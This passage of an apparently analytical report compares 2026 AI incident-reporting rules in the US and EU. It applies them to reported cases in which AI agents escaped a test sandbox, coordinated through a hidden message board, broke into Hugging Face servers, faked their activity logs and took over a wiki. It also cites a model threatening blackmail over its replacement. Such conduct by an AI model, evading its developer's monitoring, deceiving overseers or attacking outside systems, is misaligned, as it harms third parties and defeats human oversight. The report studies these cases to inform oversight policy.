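The accord's main improvement on those commitments is the use of outside auditors. Wang and colleagues could score companies on the commitments only from what the companies had chosen to publish. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could find incidents that the company had missed or kept quiet about. But audits usually cover a period that has already ended. An audit in December might have uncovered the Philadelphia tip, but the police would then have heard about it two months later than they did.

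### The ten federal practices

Later in October, NIST, NSA and CISA gave companies more practical advice by publishing ten voluntary practices for training and testing agents. The agencies grouped the practices into five stages, and the developers' failures in 2026 include an example for each stage.

| Stage | Practices | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Readiness of staff and organization | Anthropic's instructions for the random web page test did not prohibit submitting forms |
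| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity<br>4. Checking and securing the monitors | OpenAI did not run its reasoning monitor on its cyber tests |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, keeping and analyzing evidence<br>6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | OpenAI left a test running after the alert of June 27 |
| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | OpenAI restarted its cyber tests on July 7 |
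| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties<br>9. Notifying government<br>10. Sharing information publicly | OpenAI reported the Medicare portal intrusion to a general inbox |

The agencies advise developers to give agents clear instructions on the task and its limits, and to restrict the agents' network access. Where possible, they recommend a strict allowlist, which lets an agent reach only approved sites. Anthropic couldn't have used one for its random web page test, because nobody can approve a page before knowing which one it will be. For tests that need wider access, the agencies recommend sending the traffic through a monitored gateway. A developer could also block form submissions there.

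They also want developers to use throwaway machines where possible, to limit communication between agents to intended channels, and to be able to cut off an agent quickly. The first two measures would have hindered the agents that used a shared message board to organize the Hugging Face attack. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had made a similar argument the day after Anthropic's report. According to Entrepreneur, he wrote, "We must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", and called for an emergency brake that an authorized person could always use.

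Another recommendation is that each organization define in advance what counts as an incident and how to score its severity. The agencies list a common severity scale as future work. Without one, developers rate their own incidents and may rate them very differently from the people affected. Anthropic thought the Philadelphia tip had minimal impact, while the police said they were taking it "very seriously". Both views are defensible, since the company was judging what had happened and the police were also considering what could have happened. But if companies report only the incidents they consider serious, their judgment determines whether the police are told.

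### Telling the people affected

The title of the TechRadar opinion piece on the practices asks, "What about the victims?" The piece objects to the exclusion of prompt injection, but the question also applies to victims such as a police department that receives a false tip or a university whose server has run a stranger's commands. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote the practices mainly for organizations that train or test agents, not for these victims.

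The criticism is partly unfair. Coordinating with affected parties is the first practice in the reporting stage, ahead of notifying the government. The agencies also recommend that developers give outsiders a way to report incidents, so a website owner who noticed strange traffic from a developer's machines would know whom to ask. It makes sense to start with developers, because only they have the transcripts that show what an agent read, changed or copied.

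Outside channels don't help those who haven't noticed a problem, though, and the Philadelphia police and two of the organizations that Anthropic's models breached in the spring had noticed nothing. Organizations in this position depend on the developer to contact them, but a voluntary practice gives them no right to be told, and they can't complain about a missing notice if they don't know that anything happened.

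A useful notice would include the time of the event, the pages and accounts involved, and any information the agent entered or changed. The Philadelphia police could find the tip in their records once they knew to look for it. For an intrusion, the owner would also need to know which passwords or tokens the agent had seen.

Affected organizations would also benefit from their own guide. It could recommend keeping logs for longer than the usual 90 days and publishing a security contact. By an existing convention, websites list this contact in a small text file called security.txt. A published contact might not have prevented OpenAI from writing to the wrong Australian inbox, but it would have made the mistake harder to excuse.

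Notifying the government is simple when the affected party is a federal agency, and harder otherwise. A developer whose agent has broken into a private company might reasonably contact the FBI, CISA or Clayton's task force. If each assumed that another was handling the case, the report could end up like OpenAI's email to Australia. A single address for reports would prevent this, and the government could set one up without waiting for Congress.

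The tenth practice, sharing information publicly, can conflict with the eighth. Anthropic withheld the university's name, which protects the university until it fixes the flaw on its server. After that, the main reason for secrecy is to avoid embarrassment, and other universities that run the same script would benefit from the details. Anthropic could then publish a fuller account without putting anyone at risk.

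### The position in December

OpenAI disclosed its next four incidents a week after the task force's statement. The demand may have encouraged the disclosures, but the company already had its own disclosure framework and might well have published the reports anyway. Two of the reports came months after the incidents, the kind of delay the task force had said it would not tolerate.

Neither the demand nor the ten practices had become law by December 1, when Lau and colleagues described federal AI incident reporting as still limited to bills and proposals. The task force could ask any developer for a report, but the developer could decide what to include and when to send it.

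## State reporting laws and the proposed federal statute

By late July 2026, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. Only California's was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and state officials said the breach did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

### Who reports to California, and how

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in President Biden's 2023 order. Computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts towards the total.

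All these developers must report critical safety incidents, but the law sets a penalty only for "large" ones, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The state attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue for any developer in this group.

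Developers report to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) through a confidential online portal, described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. The report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer that sends the separate 24-hour alert for an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must still file this report.

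The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. A full account can take longer. OpenAI, for example, published its technical report 37 days after linking its agents to the Hugging Face attack. But SB 53 requires only a short statement, which the developer can amend later.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general may share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government. From January 2027, the Office must also give the legislature and governor an annual summary without company names. Because the law covers so few developers, a summary that protects their identities may not contain much detail.

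Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, whether or not an incident occurs. They must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face breach, according to Mission Local. He could seek a penalty if OpenAI broke its own framework, even if the company had no duty to report the breach.

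### What counts as a critical safety incident

SB 53 lists four kinds of incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This doesn't count in an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.

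A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

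The law doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques". A single minor injury is enough under the third item, while property damage counts only above $1 billion.

### Why the Hugging Face breach fell short

At a state assembly privacy committee hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold". The Office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Mission Local reported the officials' conclusion but not their reasoning for each item. Arnold and Llerena had compared the breach with the definition in July, and their analysis shows how the officials could have reached that conclusion.

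Three of the four items require actual harm. The first and third don't apply because the agents hurt nobody, even though OpenAI had clearly lost control of them in the ordinary sense. The second comes closer in one respect, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the known damage was far below $1 billion.

The fourth item requires no harm, so whether OpenAI had to report depends on it. Arnold and Llerena found each part uncertain:

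- **Deception.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company knew whether they had hidden this.
- **The evaluation exception.** KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena disagree, because the test was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception or an attack on a real company.
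- **Increased catastrophic risk.** They considered this the hardest part to satisfy, since an attack with limited financial harm and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

Arnold and Llerena have the better reading of the exception, which covers only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". If every test of hacking ability qualified, a developer could avoid reporting deception that happened during one.

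The evidence of deception also grew stronger after the hearing. Mission Local, citing the outside investigation published on August 26, reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. Together with the agents' interest in the scoring program, this looks a lot like an attempt to deceive the developer.

Snow was therefore plainly right about three items, but the fourth is less certain than his answer suggests. It depends mainly on whether the breach demonstrated an increased risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could cite Dario Amodei's September forecast about a more capable swarm to argue that it did, and OpenAI could reply that the forecast concerns future models.

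Small changes to the facts would have made the answer clearer:

| If the agents had also… | Would OpenAI have had to report? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring one patient | Very likely | Loss of control caused bodily injury |
| Caused $2 billion in property damage | Yes | The harm exceeded the $1 billion threshold |
| Caused $900 million in property damage, with no injuries | Not on that ground | The harm was below the threshold |
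| Copied an OpenAI model's weights to an outside server, with no injuries | Not on that ground | Access to weights counts only if it leads to death or injury |
| Lied to OpenAI's staff to hide preparations for an attack on a power grid | Probably | Deception demonstrated an increased catastrophic risk |

A duty to report would not have revealed much in this case. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, so its report would have been due on August 4, two weeks after its public statement. The report could have been shorter than that statement, and the public would not have seen it. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's article doesn't name them.

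### The wider definition that lawmakers dropped

An earlier draft of SB 53 would probably have covered the breach. In July 2025, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the bill required developers to report:

- any unauthorized access to model weights, whether or not anyone was hurt;
- loss of control that caused damage to property, with no minimum amount;
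- deception of the developer, with no need to show an increased catastrophic risk.

Hugging Face's losses would arguably have met the second condition, and the faked logs the third.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September 11, 2025 analysis that lawmakers narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". They limited some kinds of incident to those that result in harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed independent audits that would have started in 2030. They also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which left out people who test models for a developer from outside, as Irregular's staff do. However, they broadened the bill by lowering the threshold for a catastrophic risk, which had been more than 100 deaths or serious injuries.

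Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, also reported that technology industry lobbying weakened the law. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had worked hard with the governor to write something meaningful that Newsom would sign. Newsom's signature was not assured, because he had vetoed Wiener's stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Still, lawmakers dropped a definition that would probably have covered the breach that occurred ten months later.

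### Why California passed the law

Newsom signed SB 53 more than nine months before the Hugging Face breach, so the incidents of 2026 can't have caused it. In the law's findings, the legislature was concerned that advanced AI could pose catastrophic risks through hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. It also found that developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public.

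Much of the bill came from a group of experts that Newsom convened after his veto. In their June 2025 report, they recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. They also cited the tobacco industry, which hid what it knew about smoking and cancer, as a reason to require companies to disclose their own research on risks.

The committee's analysis cites experiments in which AI models behaved in worrying ways. In one, a Claude model that learned it would be replaced indicated that it would blackmail the engineer responsible. In another, models losing at chess tried to hack their opponent. The committee acknowledged that experts disagreed about how much such results meant. Its discussion of the risks doesn't mention any break-ins at AI developers, including the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI, which was public by then.

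The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic supported it, arguing in part that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to keep up with rivals.

The incidents contributed to calls for stronger California rules. In September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies to recommend, by November 16, how to make "a range of loss-of-control incidents" reportable, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, also called for a stronger SB 53.

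### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed it closely. Arnold and Llerena write that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, while Fischer and Presta call the definitions "essentially the same". Any differences in wording therefore seem too small to change which incidents count. The laws differ more in their deadlines and enforcement.

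| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Notable feature | Annual anonymized summary of incidents | Registration of large developers | Independent audits of compliance |

New York opened its registration portal on November 10, 2026, as Infobae (2026) reports. To operate frontier models in the state, large developers must register before January 1, 2027 and renew every two years. They will report incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, down from $10 million and $30 million in the 2025 version of the bill.

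New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one has. A company that strongly suspects its agent has caused an injury therefore can't put off reporting until it finishes investigating. California's 15-day period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to argue that a suspicion isn't yet a discovery.

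If the Hugging Face breach had qualified under New York's rule, OpenAI's report would have been due by July 23, about 12 days earlier than in California. The deadline applies only to incidents that meet the definition, and Fischer and Presta wrote on November 30 that no AI breakout so far had clearly met it.

New York's register and Illinois' audits may be more useful than the shorter deadlines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a register, a regulator at least knows which companies to ask. An auditor could also check whether a developer had wrongly judged an incident too minor to report.

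### What federal law already covers

No federal law specifically requires developers of advanced AI to report dangerous behavior by their models. A Reuters explainer published by CNA on September 16, 2026, describes several general laws that apply to some of the consequences of such behavior.

Securities rules require a public company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. Google's parent company is public, but reportedly no information was taken in Gemini's three breaches, and they were unlikely to affect the company's share price. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October, so the rule may soon apply to it too. But the rule exists to protect shareholders, and an incident can harm a small outside organization without being material to a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

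All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain types of personal information, and some federal laws do the same for industries such as healthcare and finance. These laws could apply if an agent copied medical records, but not if it only read source code or took over a server holding no personal data. The duty to notify people may also fall on the organization that was breached, which can't notify anyone until it knows about the breach.

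The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents its safety or conceals known weaknesses. The Justice Department could try to use fraud or hacking laws if a developer recklessly or knowingly allowed misconduct. Both agencies usually act after an incident has become known, so their enforcement does not replace a reporting deadline.

The gap is clearest when a developer discovers alarming behavior before it affects anyone outside the company. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. No personal data was known to have leaked, no consumer had been harmed, and OpenAI had no public shareholders to inform. A report of that discovery would have been far more useful to a government than one written after the attack on Hugging Face.

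The White House task force that demanded immediate disclosure in October has asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, to design a reporting process, according to Hoefer. A clear process would help companies that want to report, but reporting would remain voluntary.

### Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would fill much of this gap. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) dates the bill to June 25, 2026, 16 days before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted this bill either.

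The bill would work in three steps, according to the announcement in Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. First, the Commerce Department would decide which models were capable enough to pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Developers of those models would then have seven days to report dangerous activity to the department after discovering it, and could add details later. In the most serious cases, developers would still have seven days, but Commerce would have to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs within 48 hours.

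Developers would have to report:

- a model's attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown;
- unauthorized access to model weights, or their theft;
- capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI by itself;
- other risks, including those from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons.

As Moran describes them, none of these depends on death or injury. The theft of a model would be reportable even if the thief had not yet used it. The 2023 intrusion into OpenAI might still not be reportable, because the hacker did not gain access to any model weights.

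If the bill had been in force in June and July 2026, it might have required OpenAI to file a report before the attack began. On June 27, OpenAI's staff recognized that agents in a hacking test had set up a message board. If that counted as an attempt to evade oversight, a report would have been due by July 4, a week before the attack began. Staff discovered the takeover on July 5, and a report on it would have been due by July 12, when the attack was already under way. Seven days may be enough to warn the government about a general danger, but it is a long time when agents are active and the developer is about to restart a test.

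Even the June report might not have been filed. The staff hadn't considered the message board a reason to stop the test, so they might not have thought it was reportable. Commerce would also have had to designate the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and it might not have known how capable that model was. A computing threshold like the one in Biden's order would avoid the wait for a designation.

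### Rival bills and the states' power to legislate

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a broader plan in their draft Great American AI Act of June 4, 2026. It would have required large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the federal government, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. They later split the 269-page draft into smaller bills. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the breach. The breach didn't inspire the reporting requirement, which was already in the June draft.

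The FRONTIER Act would also require reviews by independent organizations and plans for managing severe risks. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined bill in December.

Democrats have put forward other approaches. One House member proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework on catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senators were also considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers for evidence that they were taking precautions. These proposals could give developers a reason to prevent incidents.

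The most disputed part of Obernolte and Trahan's plan would override state laws on how developers build AI models. This provision would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. States could still regulate how people use AI and enforce their general consumer protection and privacy laws. Trahan's office said that the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Critics object that states would lose the power to pass stronger rules, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

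Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsors the plan, argues that companies shouldn't face 50 different state laws. That argument is weak for incident reports so far, because the three existing laws use nearly the same definition. A developer could meet all three deadlines by sending the same basic facts to each state within 72 hours. The argument would be stronger if California widened its definition and the others didn't.

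A better reason for a federal law is that states often lack the expertise and authority to deal with national security threats, as Arnold and Llerena note. A federal agency could also compare reports from across the country and share them with intelligence agencies. But Congress could create a federal reporting duty without abolishing the states' own. If it adopted the states' narrow definition and overrode their laws, then for at least three years states would be unable to fix the problem that the Hugging Face breach exposed.

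SB 53 already offers a less drastic way to avoid duplicate reports. California's Office of Emergency Services can accept a federal law, regulation or guidance document in place of the state's reporting rules if the federal reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent. A developer that chooses this option violates California law if it fails to meet the federal standard. Even voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding on a developer that opted into it.

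President Trump tried to discourage state AI laws with an executive order in December 2025. Wiener called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI while telling states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. An executive order generally can't repeal a state law by itself, but Congress can override one by passing a statute.

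As of December 1, 2026, Moran's bill and its rivals were still proposals. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so supporters would have to reintroduce it.

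## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the European Union's AI Act had for almost a year required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. The European Commission, the EU's executive, couldn't yet fine a developer that failed to report, because its enforcement powers didn't begin until August 2. OpenAI told the Commission about the breach anyway, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to.

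### Who reports to whom

Article 55 of the Act places this duty on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider is roughly a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market, wherever it is based, so the Act covers OpenAI and Anthropic.

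Providers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" what they know about serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and to national authorities where appropriate. The Commission has said that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

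The EU adopted the Act in 2024, so the incidents of 2026 can't have caused this rule. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted incident reporting mandates for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

### Four kinds of harm

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of the following:

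1. a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
2. a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
3. an infringement of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights;
4. serious harm to property or the environment.

This definition is wider than the one in the US state laws in some respects. For example, harm to property only has to be "serious", whereas California's law sets a threshold of $1 billion. But all four items require that harm has already occurred. If a spy copied a model's weights and did nothing with them, the theft would not clearly fit any of the four.

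DLA Piper notes that the industry has criticized the definition because the Act leaves many of its terms vague or undefined. The European Commission (2025) drafted guidance on serious incidents that September, but for a separate duty in Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as software that screens job applicants. The draft expressly excludes the duty in Article 55.

### The Code's timetable

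The Act doesn't say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025, does. The Future of Life Institute summarizes its timetable: a first report within 2 to 15 days depending on severity, updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code sets the first deadline according to the kind of harm:

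| What the model was involved in | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The deadline for reporting a hack is shorter than that for reporting a death, probably because an attack on computers can spread while the regulator waits, and because it can take longer to establish whether a model contributed to someone's death.

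The time limit runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, so its first report would have been due by July 25. If it reported on July 21, when it told the public, its first update would have been due on August 18. If it treated the incident as resolved on August 26, when it published its technical report, the final report would have been due by October 25.

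These reports must cover the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the chain of events, the model's role, the corrective actions and the root cause, which is much more than the short description California requires. The Commission published its form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Signatories must also keep their records for at least five years, look for incidents in press reports and research, and give users and other outsiders a clear way to report them.

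### What signing the Code does

Signing the Code is voluntary, but Article 55 binds providers whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other providers must show compliance in another adequate way. Missing one of the Code's deadlines is therefore not automatically a breach of the Act. However, a signatory that misses one loses its easiest proof of compliance, and the Commission takes commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

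According to the Commission's list of signatories, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole Code, including its chapter on safety and security. xAI signed only that chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. It still has the same legal duty to report without undue delay, but it has not promised to report within a set number of days.

### Whether the Hugging Face breach was reportable

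Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition arguably doesn't cover the breach, and on a literal reading most of the definition clearly doesn't. Nobody died or was injured. Hugging Face contained the attack within days, so any disruption was not irreversible, even if a court accepted that a site for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure. The company had to clean up 41 servers, but the known damage to property was small.

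On a literal reading, the best argument may be the one about fundamental rights. The protection of personal data is a fundamental right in the EU, and the agents obtained some private data. It is unclear whether this included personal data about people in Europe. If it did, OpenAI may have infringed EU data protection law, in which case the third item would apply.

The Commission's guidelines for providers of general-purpose models include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents, which plainly covers what happened to Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, and it could rule that the Commission has added a kind of incident that lawmakers left out.

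The guidelines still matter a lot in practice because the Commission also enforces the duty. A developer that ignores them is relying on a court to take its side. This would have been especially difficult for OpenAI, which had signed a Code that sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. It could hardly have used the Code to prove its compliance while arguing that the duty doesn't cover hacking. Meta could more easily have made that argument about its own model's break-in.

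### Models that are still in testing

In their Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Hugging Face breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. One reason is that developers often test models before releasing them.

The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but it covers tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during the test phase, but that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

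The official's reading makes sense as policy, since the owner of a hacked server suffers the same harm whether or not the model was on sale, but the text gives it less support. The exception for real-world conditions is about planned trials, in which a company tests a system outside the laboratory to gather data, and an accidental escape doesn't fit that description well. The Commission's better argument is that the exclusion protects testing, and that breaking into a stranger's computers is not testing, even if it starts during a test.

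Some of the agents in OpenAI's case ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and this made the case easier for the Commission than the next one may be. If the agents in a future breach run only on an unreleased model, the Commission will have to rely entirely on the official's reading. Punto Informatico writes that this broad reading could lead to the first legal fights between the Commission and the companies.

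Lawmakers could avoid the dispute by changing the text. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, and also incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The second addition would cover nearly everything that went wrong at the developers that summer.

### What OpenAI told the AI Office

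On July 31, senior Commission officials told Reuters that OpenAI and Anthropic had informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. That means OpenAI informed the Commission no later than July 21, well within the Code's five-day deadline.

Financial Express describes these briefings as voluntary. The officials said they were in contact with the companies and expected more information, which sounds less formal than a report with a timeline and a root cause. If OpenAI gave the Commission only a short warning at first, the warning was still useful, and the Code would have given the company until July 25 to send the rest.

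OpenAI also reported its agents' takeover of the German wiki. Swissinfo's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* cites outside researchers who counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents between May 11 and July 2. On September 7, three days after the researchers published their findings, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report but would not say when.

That date matters because OpenAI's staff had known about the takeover for weeks before the press reported it. If the company filed its report in August, the EU's duty gave a regulator information that the public did not have. If it filed over the weekend after the story broke, the Commission learned little beyond what the press had already reported.

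The wiki case also fits the Act's definition less well than the Hugging Face case, since defacing a site for software developers falls far short of irreversible disruption or serious harm to property. OpenAI may have decided it was safer to report too much.

### Information requests in October and November

Fischer and Presta, citing a Euronews article of October 14, write that the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face insufficient and opened an investigation. Hardwareluxx, which relays the same article, says the Commission found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient but was only asking for information. Krone's *Warnung vor KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* likewise describes such requests as a first step towards possible investigations.

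Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, supported the more cautious version when she spoke to journalists in Lisbon on November 9. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that she said the first actions are always requests for information, and that investigations are also possible. "Investigation" is therefore too strong a word for what the Commission had begun, unless it means any official inquiry.

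Virkkunen also confirmed the complaint about disclosure, but in milder terms, saying that the companies had filed incident reports but that these did not give the Commission an overall picture. Her criticism was not a formal finding that OpenAI's notice about Hugging Face broke the law.

The October request may not have been new. The AI Office had sent its first formal requests on August 29, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set asked about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market, the same subjects that Punto Informatico lists for the October request. The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On October 9, Virkkunen said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), and the naming of OpenAI and Anthropic was probably much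 of the October news. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that the safety questions went to about ten companies.

On Friday, November 6, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The office asked how many incidents had happened, which had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their security and risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

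The Commission still had to ask for a number 15 months after the duty took effect. Virkkunen said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing. A company didn't necessarily break the law if a case first appeared in the press, because it may not have known about the case or may have judged that it wasn't serious. But the Commission can't tell which explanation is true without asking.

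By November 24, when Uuk's newsletter came out, the Commission was still gathering information. It had announced no finding against either company.

### Powers and fines

Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three powers the AI Office can use in sequence. It can demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model or have it removed from the EU market.

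The Commission can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, compared with up to $1 million per violation in California. Ignoring a request for information or giving a misleading answer can also lead to a fine.

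By late November, the Commission had publicly used only the first power and had fined nobody. It would have difficulty fining OpenAI for how the company reported the breach in July. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* notes that the duties had applied since 2025 but that the Commission could investigate and fine only from August 2, 2026. OpenAI could object to a penalty for conduct before that date, but that objection wouldn't cover its later updates or its answers to the November questions. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, but GPT-5.6 Sol is too recent to qualify.

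The Commission has added 38 people to the AI Office and opened a confidential channel for technology workers to report possible violations, according to Financial Express. The channel can help the Commission learn about incidents that companies don't report. In a 2024 open letter, employees of OpenAI and other developers had asked for a way to reach regulators. A worker who knew about the German wiki in August 2026 could have used the channel to report it.

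Uuk reports that several advocacy groups and researchers, including Stuart Russell, asked the Commission in an open letter to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and market removal if necessary. They also want the EU to be able to check what providers declare about themselves, because the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

GovAI notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation after an incident, so the AI Office relies mostly on the developer's account. Evaluating a model could show that it tends to break out of its test environment, but not whether it already has. To find an incident that a company left out of its reports, the Office would need the company's logs or an employee willing to talk.

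## Voluntary disclosure and mandated reporting compared

The dates of the 2026 incidents show where delays occurred, and therefore how much time a reporting deadline could have saved, although no one can test what would have happened under different reporting laws.

### Where the time went

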